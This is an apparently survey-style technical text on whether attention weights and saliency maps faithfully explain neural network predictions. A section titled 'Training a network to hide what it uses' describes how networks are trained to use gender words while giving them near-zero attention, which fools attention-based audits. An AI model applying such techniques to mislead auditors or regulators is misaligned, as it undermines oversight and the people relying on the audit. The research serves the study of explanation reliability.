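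This does not test what the BiLSTM relied on, because the token-level network receives only the word "was", without any information from "waste" that the BiLSTM's state at that position may contain. If an adversary uses states that mix information from several words, its weights would be useless to a network without mixing, even if they accurately described the adversary's own calculation. The result fits Jain and Wallace's diagnosis as well as it fits the reply.

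The adversary itself is the fourth test, and it answers the first objection. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole network, with one set of parameters for all texts, to minimise

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where $b$ is the original network, $a$ the adversary, and KL another measure of the difference between two sets of weights. A larger $\lambda$ buys more difference in attention at the price of less faithful imitation.

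Such adversaries exist. On IMDB, one reached an average JSD of 0.615, close to the maximum, with an F1 score of 0.905, no worse than the original. On the diabetes task, an adversary with a JSD of 0.646 scored 0.690, compared with 0.775 for the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but say the text-by-text search made manipulation look much easier than it is.

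Jain and Wallace had revised their paper after an earlier blog post made some of these arguments. In the revision, they acknowledge that the network's attention component might assign the adversarial weights a low likelihood, and that a prediction may have several plausible explanations. They argue that a model should then highlight all of them, but accept that others may be satisfied with one sufficient explanation.

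The remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "explanation". If an explanation only has to be plausible, the existence of another plausible one is not a problem. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that very different weights for the same prediction are a problem if an explanation must identify the words responsible for the output. They also don't dispute that a word's vector can contain information from other words. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), they tell general readers that the vector for "movie" may be only 80% "movie", with the rest coming from "the" and "good".

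### Training a network to hide what it uses

A trained adversary can also be a practical threat, for instance if a company has to show a regulator that its hiring software ignores gender. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained networks that use certain words while giving them almost no attention. They marked the forbidden words with a vector $m$, which is 1 at those words and 0 elsewhere, and added a penalty to the training objective:

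$$R=-\lambda\log(1-\alpha^\top m)$$

The term in brackets is the attention left for all the other words, so the penalty grows as the forbidden words gain weight.

In one task, the networks used biographies to distinguish surgeons from other physicians. Pruthi and colleagues had skewed the data so that gender words would help. The table gives accuracy, followed by the share of attention on gender words. For BERT, this share is an average over attention heads.

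| Network | Gender words removed | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty ($\lambda=0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors only | 93.8% | 96.3%, attention 51.4% | 96.2%, attention 4.6% |
| BiLSTM | 93.3% | 96.4%, attention 50.3% | 96.4%, attention 0.08% |
| BERT | 95.0% | 97.2%, attention 13.9% | 97.2%, attention 0.01% |

The networks' accuracy stays above the level they reach without gender words, so they must still be using those words. An auditor who looked only at the attention weights would conclude that the networks were not using them.

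The architectures got around the penalty in different ways. Pruthi and colleagues showed this on a second task, in which the pronouns in a biography completely determine the label. After training, they set the attention on the pronouns to zero. The BiLSTM still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, because its recurrent connections had copied the information into neighbouring states. The network that used only word vectors fell to about 50%, because it cannot move information between words before the attention layer. It had instead made the pronouns' vectors longer, which made up for their small weights. A weight of 0.005 on a vector of length 100 contributes as much to the average as a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 1.

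Even without mixing, a small attention weight does not prove that a word had a small effect. With BERT, Pruthi and colleagues blocked the exchange of information between forbidden and permitted words at every layer, leaving only the classification token to read from both. The training penalty still lowered the attention on forbidden words while the model kept using them, even when it targeted whichever head gave those words the most attention.

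Training models to keep attention off the forbidden words sometimes reduced their accuracy. When each input was a film review followed by an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia, and every word of the review was forbidden, the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%, while BERT's stayed above 90%. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the smaller networks lacked the capacity to classify the review and keep attention off it at the same time.

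They also tried tasks where the right alignment is known, such as reversing a sequence. Attention on the correct input token dropped from 94.1% to 0.01%, while accuracy remained at 99.8%. Performance fell more in English-to-German translation. When they cut attention on the aligned words from 20.6% to 1.1%, BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation, fell from 24.4 to 20.6.

In these experiments the network computes the misleading weights itself, which answers the objection that no real network would produce them. The experiments do not show that ordinary training produces such weights. Pruthi and colleagues conclude more narrowly that anyone who wants to learn from attention weights has to know the network's training objective. This is a serious limitation when auditing someone else's system, because the auditor may not know that objective.

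### Which tasks depend on the weights

Most of the early evidence came from classifying single texts. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) thought this explained the negative results. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, they shuffled the attention weights of trained recurrent networks on three kinds of task.

| Task | Measure | Original weights | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
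| IMDB film reviews | Accuracy | 90.7% | 85.6% |
| Yelp reviews | Accuracy | 66.7% | 58.9% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | Accuracy | 75.7% | 34.7% |
| CNN questions | Accuracy | 63.4% | 8.6% |
| English-to-German captions | BLEU | 31.3 | 1.6 |

Vashishth and colleagues argue that attention over a single text works as a gate. The score for each state depends only on that state and some fixed parameters, so the layer just scales each state up or down. In tasks with two texts, the score also depends on the second text, and in translation it depends on what the network has produced so far. They conclude that attention is interpretable in two-text tasks and translation, but not in single-text classification.

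The drop on SNLI can be explained by the network's design. In the network the paper describes, the output layer receives only a weighted average of the first sentence's states. The second sentence can affect the answer only through the weights, so shuffling them destroys most of the information about it. Accuracy falls to 34.7%, about what guessing among three labels would give. This shows that the weights are necessary, but not that the most heavily weighted words are the most important.

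Jain and Wallace's results suggest that the type of task is not the main factor, because changing the encoder made a large difference on the same tasks. On CNN and bAbI, which are both two-text tasks, their BiLSTMs had some of the lowest correlations, between 0.17 and 0.30, while the averaging encoder's correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

Vashishth and colleagues also shuffled the attention weights of transformers, using BERT for tasks on single texts and pairs of texts, and the original transformer design for translation. Shuffling substantially affected performance on all three types of task, including single-text classification, where it had little effect on recurrent networks. In the translation model, shuffling did the most damage in the first layers of the decoder and in the attention that links the decoder to the encoder, because shuffling there almost stops information from passing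 between the two.

The difference in architecture explains the contrast better than the difference in task. A BiLSTM has already combined the words before its attention layer, whereas shuffling a transformer's attention weights scrambles everything that its later layers receive. The transformer's sensitivity to shuffling therefore comes from its architecture and is weak evidence that a weight in any one layer measures a word's importance.

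### Redirecting attention in language models

The networks in these experiments classify, translate or answer from a fixed text. Decoder language models, the type used in current chatbots, predict the next token from the ones before it. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tried to redirect attention in four small decoder models: GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-3.2.

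Dangal and Shakya studied function tokens, which here means articles, prepositions and punctuation. One hypothesis is that these tokens help a model retain earlier context. If they do so by receiving attention, giving them more attention should help. Dangal and Shakya added a constant $\delta$ to the score of every function token before the softmax, in all layers and heads.

Before looking at the outcome, they checked that the attention weights had changed. At $\delta=2$, the mean weight on function tokens five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT (16%) and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in the smaller LLaMA (24%). These percentages are relative to a small average weight, so they do not mean that 16 to 24% of all attention shifted.

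The intervention did not significantly improve performance in GPT-2 or the smaller LLaMA. In OPT it raised performance by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but lowered it slightly at longer distances, so the net effect was about zero. In the larger LLaMA it lowered performance by as much as 5 points, but that result comes from only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does but does not control it.

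That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The increase was modest compared with the wholesale shuffling in earlier work, and the study did not verify it at distances of 40 to 90 tokens, where several of the null results lie. It is also unclear what outcome the study measured. It reports "degradation", which its methods define as the fall in attention with distance. If the same definition applies here, the outcome was another measure of attention, and the experiment did not test the models' predictions.

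In a separate experiment that measured behaviour, each model read four made-up facts and had to rank the right name above three distractors. With the target 80 tokens back, OPT succeeded 84.0% of the time and the smaller LLaMA 58.5%, against about 25% by chance. This matches what attention would predict, because attention falls off more steeply in LLaMA and a steeper fall would predict worse retrieval. Dangal and Shakya cite the same steeper fall but say that the result runs opposite to what attention would predict.

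The argument is stronger when each model is considered separately. As the distance increased from 10 to 80 tokens, OPT's accuracy rose from 36.0% and LLaMA's from 35.5%, while average attention at those distances fell sharply. However, the spacing between the facts changed along with the distance, which may explain some of the improvement.

Dangal and Shakya also inserted new commas at likely clause boundaries. In GPT-2, at 80 tokens, the commas lowered the probability of the target word by 0.007, while random content words lowered it by 0.029. Dangal and Shakya suggest that a comma is useful for what the model computes at its position, and that extra attention to an existing comma adds nothing to that computation. The content words went into random positions rather than clause boundaries, so the smaller drop could be due to the position as much as to the comma.

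## What attention weights leave out in transformers

A map of a transformer's attention weights doesn't show the size of the value vectors the weights multiply or what later layers do with the result. Researchers have proved some consequences of these omissions for single heads and very small networks, and have measured others in trained models.

### Different weights with the same output

A head's weights affect the rest of the network only through the head's output. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, asked whether that output determines the weights. They write it as $AT$. Row $i$ of $A$ contains the weights with which token $i$ reads all the tokens, and row $j$ of $T$ is token $j$'s value vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix. With $d_s$ tokens, $T$ has $d_s$ rows. They all derive from value vectors of length $d_v$, so at most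 $d_v$ of them are linearly independent. In a longer sequence, some weighted combinations of the rows therefore add up to zero. If $\tilde a$ is a list of coefficients with $\tilde aT=0$, then

$$(a+\tilde a)T=aT$$

and the head produces the same output with the weights $a+\tilde a$ as with $a$. The possible $\tilde a$ form a space of dimension at least $d_s-d_v$.

For a text of 512 tokens and value vectors of length 64, as in BERT, each row of attention weights can change in at least $512-64=448$ independent directions without changing the head's output. Requiring the weights to sum to one leaves at least 447. The weights must also stay non-negative, but softmax makes every weight strictly positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions is allowed. If a weight is already close to zero, any direction that lowers it allows only a tiny step, and the alternative weights may then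 look much like the original ones.

The earlier example of three words with states 1, 0.5 and 0 is a small case of this. The weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) gave the same average. Fixing the average and the sum of the three weights leaves $3-1-1=1$ free direction, which is $(1,-2,1)$. Jain and Wallace's adversarial search used the same freedom in recurrent networks.

Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the component of each row that cannot affect the output, and call the remainder effective attention. In the example, both sets of weights become (0.4, 0.2, 0), with no weight on the third word, whose state is zero. Effective attention weights can be negative and need not sum to one. On Wikipedia texts of up to 128 tokens, BERT's effective attention was identical to its ordinary attention up to 64 tokens and increasingly different beyond that. In the middle layers, BERT gives large weights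 to the separator token, which marks the boundary between two passages. These large weights disappeared from effective attention, so they had no effect on the heads' output.

The proof does not account for how a head computes its weights. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that the scores before softmax are products of queries and keys, so the rank of the score matrix cannot exceed the length of a key vector. Other weights are real alternatives only if a score matrix within this limit could produce them. The team sampled film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and constructed 1,000 alternatives for each. Every alternative required a score matrix of higher rank than keys of length 64 allow.

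The objection resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply to Jain and Wallace. However, the experiment is weaker than it looks, because low-rank matrices are such a vanishingly small part of all matrices that random alternatives would miss them even if suitable ones existed. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude only that the weights are more identifiable than the earlier proof implied, and still not guaranteed to be unique. Lengthening the value vectors to 512 removes most of the problem. In small one-layer classifiers with keys of length 64, this did not lower accuracy on film reviews (87.7%, against 80.3% for the usual design).

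Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, offer a version of effective attention that always sums to one. Its values can be negative, although they argue otherwise. For the states 1, 0.5 and 0 with weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, their projection gives 0.758, 0.333 and −0.092.

Anyone with access to the network can read the attention weights it used. But part of each row of weights may have no effect, and a heat map of the raw weights does not separate that part from the rest.

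### Equally good networks with different attention

The argument so far concerns one head and one text. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, compare whole networks that solve the same task. The task uses Dyck languages, which consist of balanced brackets of several types. For example, "[()]" is valid but "([)]" is not. The textbook way to process such a string is to keep a stack of the open brackets. Earlier researchers had seen attention heads that seemed to do this by attending to the last unmatched bracket.

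Wen and colleagues studied two-layer transformers whose first layer outputs only the type and depth of each bracket. Let $e_{\text{open}}$ and $e_{\text{close}}$ be the first layer's vectors for a matching pair, and $e$ and $e'$ its vectors for any two closing brackets. Under mild conditions, a network that predicts optimally at every length must satisfy

$$(e_{\text{open}}-e_{\text{close}})^\top W_K^\top W_Q\,(e-e')=0$$

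where $W_K$ and $W_Q$ are the second layer's key and query matrices. The gap between the scores of an opening bracket and its partner has to be the same whichever closing bracket is attending. The pair's contributions can then cancel, as they should, since a closed pair has no bearing on what comes next. For suitable first-layer vectors, the condition is also sufficient.

Many different attention patterns satisfy this condition, including uniform attention, which gives every earlier token the same weight. In the string "([]", if the value vector of "]" is the opposite of the one for "[", the two cancel and the average of the three vectors contains only "(". The layers above can then predict that the next closing bracket must be ")". The information about which bracket is still open comes from the value vectors, not the attention weights. Networks with attention fixed to be uniform reached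 over 99% accuracy.

Ordinary training did not favour the stack-like pattern either. Wen and colleagues trained small networks, with two layers of one head each, from 40 random starting points. All the trained networks predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy. To measure how much two attention patterns differed, they summed the squared differences between the weights. On one test string, this sum averaged 2.20 for networks with position information and 2.27 for networks without it, compared with 2.85 for completely random patterns. When they fixed the first layer to output only type and depth, the average fell to 0.24. Much of the variety therefore came from differences in the first layer, although fixing that layer in different ways also led to different patterns.

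Two networks may attend differently because they compute differently, and each set of weights could then be a fair description of its own network. The variety is therefore evidence against inferring the structure of the task from one network's attention, and less directly against inferring what that network did. The uniform case is more damaging because the weights are the same for every string of a given length, so they contain no information about the brackets, yet the network solves the task. Natural language is much richer than brackets, and Wen and colleagues do not rule out that interpretable patterns sometimes emerge.

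### An exact comparison, and the case for saliency

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) compares a model's attention weights with post-hoc explanations, which an analyst computes after training from gradients or from the outputs for altered texts. The model is simple enough to allow exact formulas. It has one attention layer with several heads, and a linear output that reads only from the classification token, a token added to collect information about the whole text.

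One head is enough to show the difference. Let $v_t$ be the value vector of word $t$, $w$ the head's output weights and $\alpha_t$ the attention on the word. The head contributes $f=\sum_t\alpha_t\,(w\cdot v_t)$ to the score. If $q$ is the classification token's query, $d$ the length of a key and $e_t$ the word's input vector, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_t}=\alpha_t\Big(W_v^\top w+\frac{w\cdot v_t-f}{\sqrt d}\,W_k^\top q\Big)$$

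The attention weight is one factor. The first term in the brackets describes the effect of changing what the word contributes, and the second describes the effect of changing how much attention it receives. The attention weight contains neither $w$ nor $v_t$. If the sign of $w$ were reversed, every positive review would be classified as negative, but the attention map would stay the same.

Their opening example is the sentence "attention based explanations are popular but questionable", which they gave to a sentiment classifier. The average and maximum attention weights across heads both ranked "popular" first. Gradient methods and LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of a text, did not. Only LIME and gradient times input marked "questionable" as counting against a positive verdict. For example, if the attention weights on "popular" and "questionable" are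 0.6 and 0.4, and $w\cdot v_t$ is 1 and −2 respectively, their contributions are 0.6 and −0.8, so "questionable" decides the outcome despite receiving less attention.

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods, despite their own flaws, capture more useful information than attention weights alone. Their model has no skip connections, normalisation or feed-forward blocks, so their formulas do not apply to BERT. But adding those parts seems unlikely to make the weights alone more informative.

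Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that saliency methods suit the usual goal of attention-based explanation better than attention weights do. They observe that most papers on attention as explanation try to identify which input words mattered for a prediction, and that the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods are designed for this purpose and generally follow the computation from the input words to the output. An attention weight describes a single step, at which the vectors may already mix information from several words. Convenience is not a good reason to prefer attention, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. Bastings and Filippova also find it odd that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves.

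This argument is convincing against attention but less so for any particular alternative, and Bastings and Filippova endorse none. A method designed to measure a word's influence can still fail to do so, as guided backpropagation did for pixels. Layer normalisation interferes with gradient times input in transformers, although that method still beat last-layer attention in Ali and colleagues' later tests. Bastings and Filippova concede that some saliency methods are unreliable, that erasing words creates unnatural texts, and that one score per word cannot express how words interact. They also accept that attention may serve other users and purposes.

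### Rollout across layers

Lopardo and colleagues did not have to decide how to combine layers, because their model has only one layer. In a deep transformer, each layer mixes the tokens further. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to measure this mixing in BERT and found that a token's own word contributed less to its vector in each successive layer, although it usually remained the largest single contributor.

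Attention rollout tries to trace the weights back to the input words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average each layer's weights over its heads to get a matrix $\bar A^{(l)}$. They then mix it equally with the identity matrix $I$, to represent the skip connection. Multiplying the results gives the rollout $R$:

$$\hat A^{(l)}=\tfrac12\bar A^{(l)}+\tfrac12I,\qquad R^{(l)}=\hat A^{(l)}R^{(l-1)},\qquad R^{(0)}=I$$

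Suppose a text has two tokens and the first layer's mixed matrix has the rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9). In the second layer, the first token attends only to the second, so its raw weights are (0, 1). After mixing with the identity they are (0.5, 0.5), and the rollout is

$$0.5\times(0.8,\,0.2)+0.5\times(0.1,\,0.9)=(0.45,\,0.55)$$

The raw weights gave the first word nothing, whereas the rollout gives it 45%.

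Abnar and Zuidema tested this on a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. For 2,000 sentences, they replaced each word with a placeholder and recorded how much the prediction changed. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention and 0.71 for rollout, but the first layer's raw attention reached 0.69. On a smaller version of BERT trained to classify film reviews, the correlation with gradients was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and finds the largest flow from each word to the output. It did about as well as rollout or slightly better, but takes far longer to compute.

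Rollout leaves out most of the network. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) lists the value and output matrices, the normalisation and the feed-forward blocks as omitted. Rollout also assumes an equal split between attention and the skip connection, whatever the sizes of the two vectors in a given layer. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout takes no account of which class the network scores highest. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, it gives the same map for both classes.

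Depth causes a further problem. Biccari and colleagues measure how much the rows of the rollout matrix still differ from each other:

$$\kappa(R)=\frac12\max_{i,k}\sum_j|R_{ij}-R_{kj}|$$

When $\kappa$ is small, every token has nearly the same profile over the input, so the rollout no longer distinguishes one token's sources from another's. Sixt and colleagues had found the same tendency in products of positive relevance matrices. In the two-token example, $\kappa$ is 0.7 for the first layer. If all 12 layers of a network had that matrix, $\kappa$ for the full rollout would be $0.7^{12}$, or about 0.014, and the rollout would assign about a third of each token's weight to the first word and two thirds to the second. In transformers that Biccari and colleagues trained to predict people's age from blood chemistry and similar data, the rows grew more alike with depth. Biccari and colleagues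 use rollout only to study how attention spreads, and do not offer it as a faithful explanation.

Abnar and Zuidema worked with encoders, where every token can attend to every other. They warned that rollout will be biased toward the start of the text in a decoder, where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. For example, suppose a decoder has three tokens, and each spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can attend to. After 12 layers, rollout assigns 94% of the third token's vector to the first token, even though the third token gives all three equal attention in every layer.

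### The size of what the weight carries

Rollout treats all value vectors as if they were the same size. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, dropped that assumption for single layers. A head's output for token $i$ is a sum of weighted vectors,

$$y_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)W^O$$

and they score each token $j$ by the length of its whole term, $\|\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\|$. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.01 contributes 0.009, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 1 contributes 0.1, about eleven times as much.

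Kobayashi and colleagues examined all 144 heads of BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The classification token, the separator and punctuation get most of the attention weight, but they contribute little when contribution is measured by the length of the weighted vector. The rank correlation between a token's weight and the length of its vector before weighting was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary words, so the heads that attend most to the separator tend to compute the shortest vectors for it. BERT also gives frequent words shorter vectors, while the attention weights show almost no relation to frequency. Pruthi and colleagues had earlier found the opposite pattern in a small network trained to hide its use of pronouns, which put small weights on long vectors.

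Kobayashi and colleagues tested attention weights and vector lengths in a German-to-English translation model. They paired German words with the English words that received the largest scores and compared the pairs with human ones. When the English word was the one the decoder was taking as input, the best layer's error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with lengths, compared with 28.4% for a standard alignment program. For the word it was about to produce, the best layer's error rates were much higher, at 47.7% and 41.4%, so the improvement from using lengths does not make every layer's attention a usable alignment.

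Scoring vectors by their length leaves out their direction. Two vectors of length 1 that point in opposite directions cancel when added, but each still gets a score of 1. A long vector also gets a high score even if it points in a direction that has no effect on the later layers. Including length therefore corrects only one omission in attention weights, and only within a single attention layer.

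### Attention sinks

The separator in BERT is an early example of an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of the attention but carries little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, traces the concept to work on decoder language models, in which the first token dominates. It reports that in LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of the heads. Sinks also occur on punctuation and, in vision transformers, on patches of plain background.

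The number of attention sinks found depends on how a sink is defined. One criterion adds up the attention each token receives and counts the token as a sink if its total is far above the average, for instance more than 1,000 times the average. The weights each token assigns sum to 1, so the average total is always 1, and no token's total can exceed the number of tokens in the text. With that threshold, a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer cannot contain a sink.

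A widely discussed explanation starts from the same constraint, which is that softmax forces each token to distribute all of its attention, even when nothing in the text is relevant to what the head does. In that case, the head can keep its output small by putting most of the attention on a token with a very short value vector. Suppose such a token gets a score of 10 and three others get 0. Softmax then gives it a weight of 0.9999, and the head's output is close to zero. With equal scores, the head would have added the average of four unrelated vectors.

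The short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues measured at the separator fit this account. So does earlier work they cite, which found that changing the size of these weights in BERT does not affect its predictions of masked words. Su and colleagues add that sinks are reduced by gates, which let a network scale down what attention brings in. On this account, a large weight can mean that the head is idle, whereas readers of a heat map take a bright spot to mean that the token matters.

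### High-norm patches in vision transformers

The corresponding discovery in vision came from flaws in the attention maps of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. Its predecessor, DINO, was known for attention maps that follow the outlines of objects. DINOv2 did better on most tasks, but its maps had isolated bright spots, often in the background, and a method that uses the features to locate objects worked less well. In 2024, Darcet and colleagues traced the spots to a few patches whose output vectors were far longer than the rest. They proposed that large networks repurpose patches with redundant content, such as a stretch of sky, to store information about the whole image.

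In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments on more models. They trained simple classifiers to predict either a patch's position or the object in the image from that patch's vector alone. In the table, "longest" means the longest 2% of patch vectors in each model, so every model has some, even if they aren't unusually long. Each cell gives the accuracy for ordinary patches, then for the longest.

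| Model | Do a few patches stand out? | Position, ordinary / longest | Object, ordinary / longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | Yes | 45.5% / 7.6% | 50.0% / 68.3% |
| DINOv2, small | No | 28.1% / 19.2% | 55.6% / 57.0% |
| DeiT3, medium | Yes | 7.5% / 7.1% | 69.2% / 79.0% |
| OpenCLIP, base | Yes | 6.8% / 8.2% | 59.2% / 69.5% |
| Swin, small | Yes, in coherent clusters | 19.4% / 13.4% | 74.1% / 76.2% |
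| PVT, b2 | Yes | 37.8% / 100% | 69.3% / 63.5% |

The giant DINOv2 fits the original account well. Its long vectors have lost information about their position and carry more information about the image as a whole. In DeiT3 and OpenCLIP, the long vectors also clearly carry more information about the whole image, but they show hardly any loss of position information on this measure. Swin and PVT, which process images at several resolutions, differ from all three models, and in PVT the pattern is reversed.

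Darcet and colleagues had connected the problem with models of more than 300 million parameters. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found it in small versions of DeiT3 and OpenCLIP, but not in the original DINO or in the small and base versions of DINOv2. They also distinguish patches that draw a lot of attention, which appear as bright spots in the attention map, from patches with unusually long vectors. The earlier paper had treated the two as one, but the large DINOv2 has bright spots without correspondingly long vectors.

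### What registers do to the map

Darcet and colleagues fixed this by adding a few empty tokens, called registers, to the input and retraining the network from scratch. The network then stores its global information in the registers, and the spots disappear from the picture. Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed this for DINOv2, the only model in their study with a public version trained with registers. Accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly, from 86.9% to 87.3% for the giant version.

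Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, got much the same effect without retraining. In an OpenCLIP model, the long outlier vectors first appear after the feed-forward block of the sixth layer, and fewer than ten of its units are strongly active at those patches. The researchers could move the outliers to any patch, and even arrange them in the shape of a heart, by copying such a unit's highest activation to the chosen patch and setting it to zero everywhere else. They then added one blank token to the input and moved the outliers there. The attention maps became as clean as those of a network trained with registers, and accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed (77.4% before and 77.5% after).

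Simply switching the units off lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by about 20%. The network depends on whatever it stores in these tokens, unlike the separator token that an idle head attends to. A bright patch of sky in the original map therefore correctly showed where the classification token had read from, but it was misleading about the picture, since the sky itself was probably unimportant.

Cleaner maps are better for some purposes. Jiang and colleagues report a gain of about 20 percentage points in locating objects without labels. That task measures how well the network's features line up with objects, which is close to what makes a map plausible, but a network can rely on something other than the object. Moving the outliers into registers also removes them from view. If the classification token gives 0.6 of its attention to a register, 0.3 to a dog and 0.1 to the grass, software that draws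 only the patches and rescales them to the full range of brightness will show a bright dog on a dark lawn. The map leaves out the register, which received more than half of the attention, and does not show which parts of the image contributed to the register.

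## Tests against a known or measured answer

Randomisation tests do not need a correct saliency map for comparison, so they cannot show whether a map is right. To test that, researchers need an answer to compare the map with. Some create one by training a network on data in which a chosen cue reveals the label. Others remove the parts of the input that a map highlights and measure how much the network's performance drops. Others use human annotations, such as radiologists' outlines of disease on X-rays.

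### Planting a cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A CNN trained on these pictures got 97% accuracy on skies and forests without animals, so it had learned to use the background. They then compared the maps of 15 methods with a mask that covered only the background. For 13 methods the similarity (SSIM) was between 0.44 and 0.70, while a random map scored about zero. They also report scores of 0.78 to 0.98 against another mask, but they built it partly from each method's own map of the empty background, so those scores partly compare a method with itself.

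The 97% shows that the CNN could use the background, but does not show that it used only the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on the same data and got high accuracy on backgrounds alone, on animals alone and on both together. A map that highlights the dog might therefore be correct, even though the mask would count it as wrong.

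Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to destroy every other cue. They took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that the birds no longer predicted anything. Then they altered only the images with a positive label, for instance by adding a watermark or changing the brightness of a region. A network that ignores the alteration can expect no more than 50% accuracy, so one that scores above 95% must be using it. If $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ and $F$ the altered region, the share of the map that falls in the right place is

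$$\text{Attr}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_i|s_i|}$$

and it should be close to 1. Where each class has its own alteration, $F$ has to include both regions. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, a network can recognise the second class by the empty top edge.

They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks (a type of CNN) with five kinds of alteration, and 70 of them passed 95%. On those 70, none of the five saliency methods consistently put close to 100% of its scores in the correct regions. SHAP did best, with 69% of its scores in regions that covered 40% of the image on average. A random map would have put 40% there, so SHAP got about halfway from chance to the correct answer. The gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME did worse.

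Other bugs were even less visible in the maps. When Adebayo and colleagues gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, the maps for those images looked much like the maps from a network trained on correct labels, with an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99. This is perhaps unsurprising, since a wrong label doesn't change where the object is in the image. They also made maps for pictures of clothes using a network trained on handwritten digits. The gradient maps had an SSIM of 0.7 with those from a network trained on clothes, although the two sets of maps ranked the pixels in unrelated orders.

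### Cues that the tester does not suspect

In all these tests the researchers knew where to look, but an engineer checking a medical network usually does not. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital tag to every image of a child who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as reliant on the tag only if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into the pre-puberty class. For comparison, they used networks in which the tag moved less than 10% of images into that class.

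| SSIM between maps, hand X-rays | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that uses the tag, against a mask of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Network that ignores the tag, against the same mask | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| The two networks' maps for images without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Guided backpropagation scores highest for highlighting the tag, both in the network that uses it and in the one that ignores it. The difference between the two scores is more informative than either score alone, and on that measure integrated gradients does just as well (0.21 against 0.20). The plain gradient barely separates the two networks. On a similar task with dog breeds, its maps matched the tag slightly better when the network ignored it (0.76) than when the network used it (0.71). Gradient maps may highlight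 the tag simply because it has sharp edges.

The last row of the table represents a tester who has no tagged images. Guided backpropagation then gives nearly the same maps for the sound and defective networks. The other methods' maps differ more, but noise also lowers SSIM, and a tester with only one network has no second set of maps for comparison. Even a faithful map cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can confirm a suspicion about a visible cue if the tester chooses images containing the cue and explains the class associated with it. When the cue was a blurred background, the methods were poor at showing it, even to someone who knew about it.

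### One object among several

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) evaluated saliency maps using questions about computer-generated images, each showing 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface. A question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" has one relevant object, so a correct map should highlight that object. They tested a Relation Network, which processes the image with a small CNN and the question with an LSTM. It answered 98.2% of such questions correctly.

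| Method | Share of the map on the target | Share on any object |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 |

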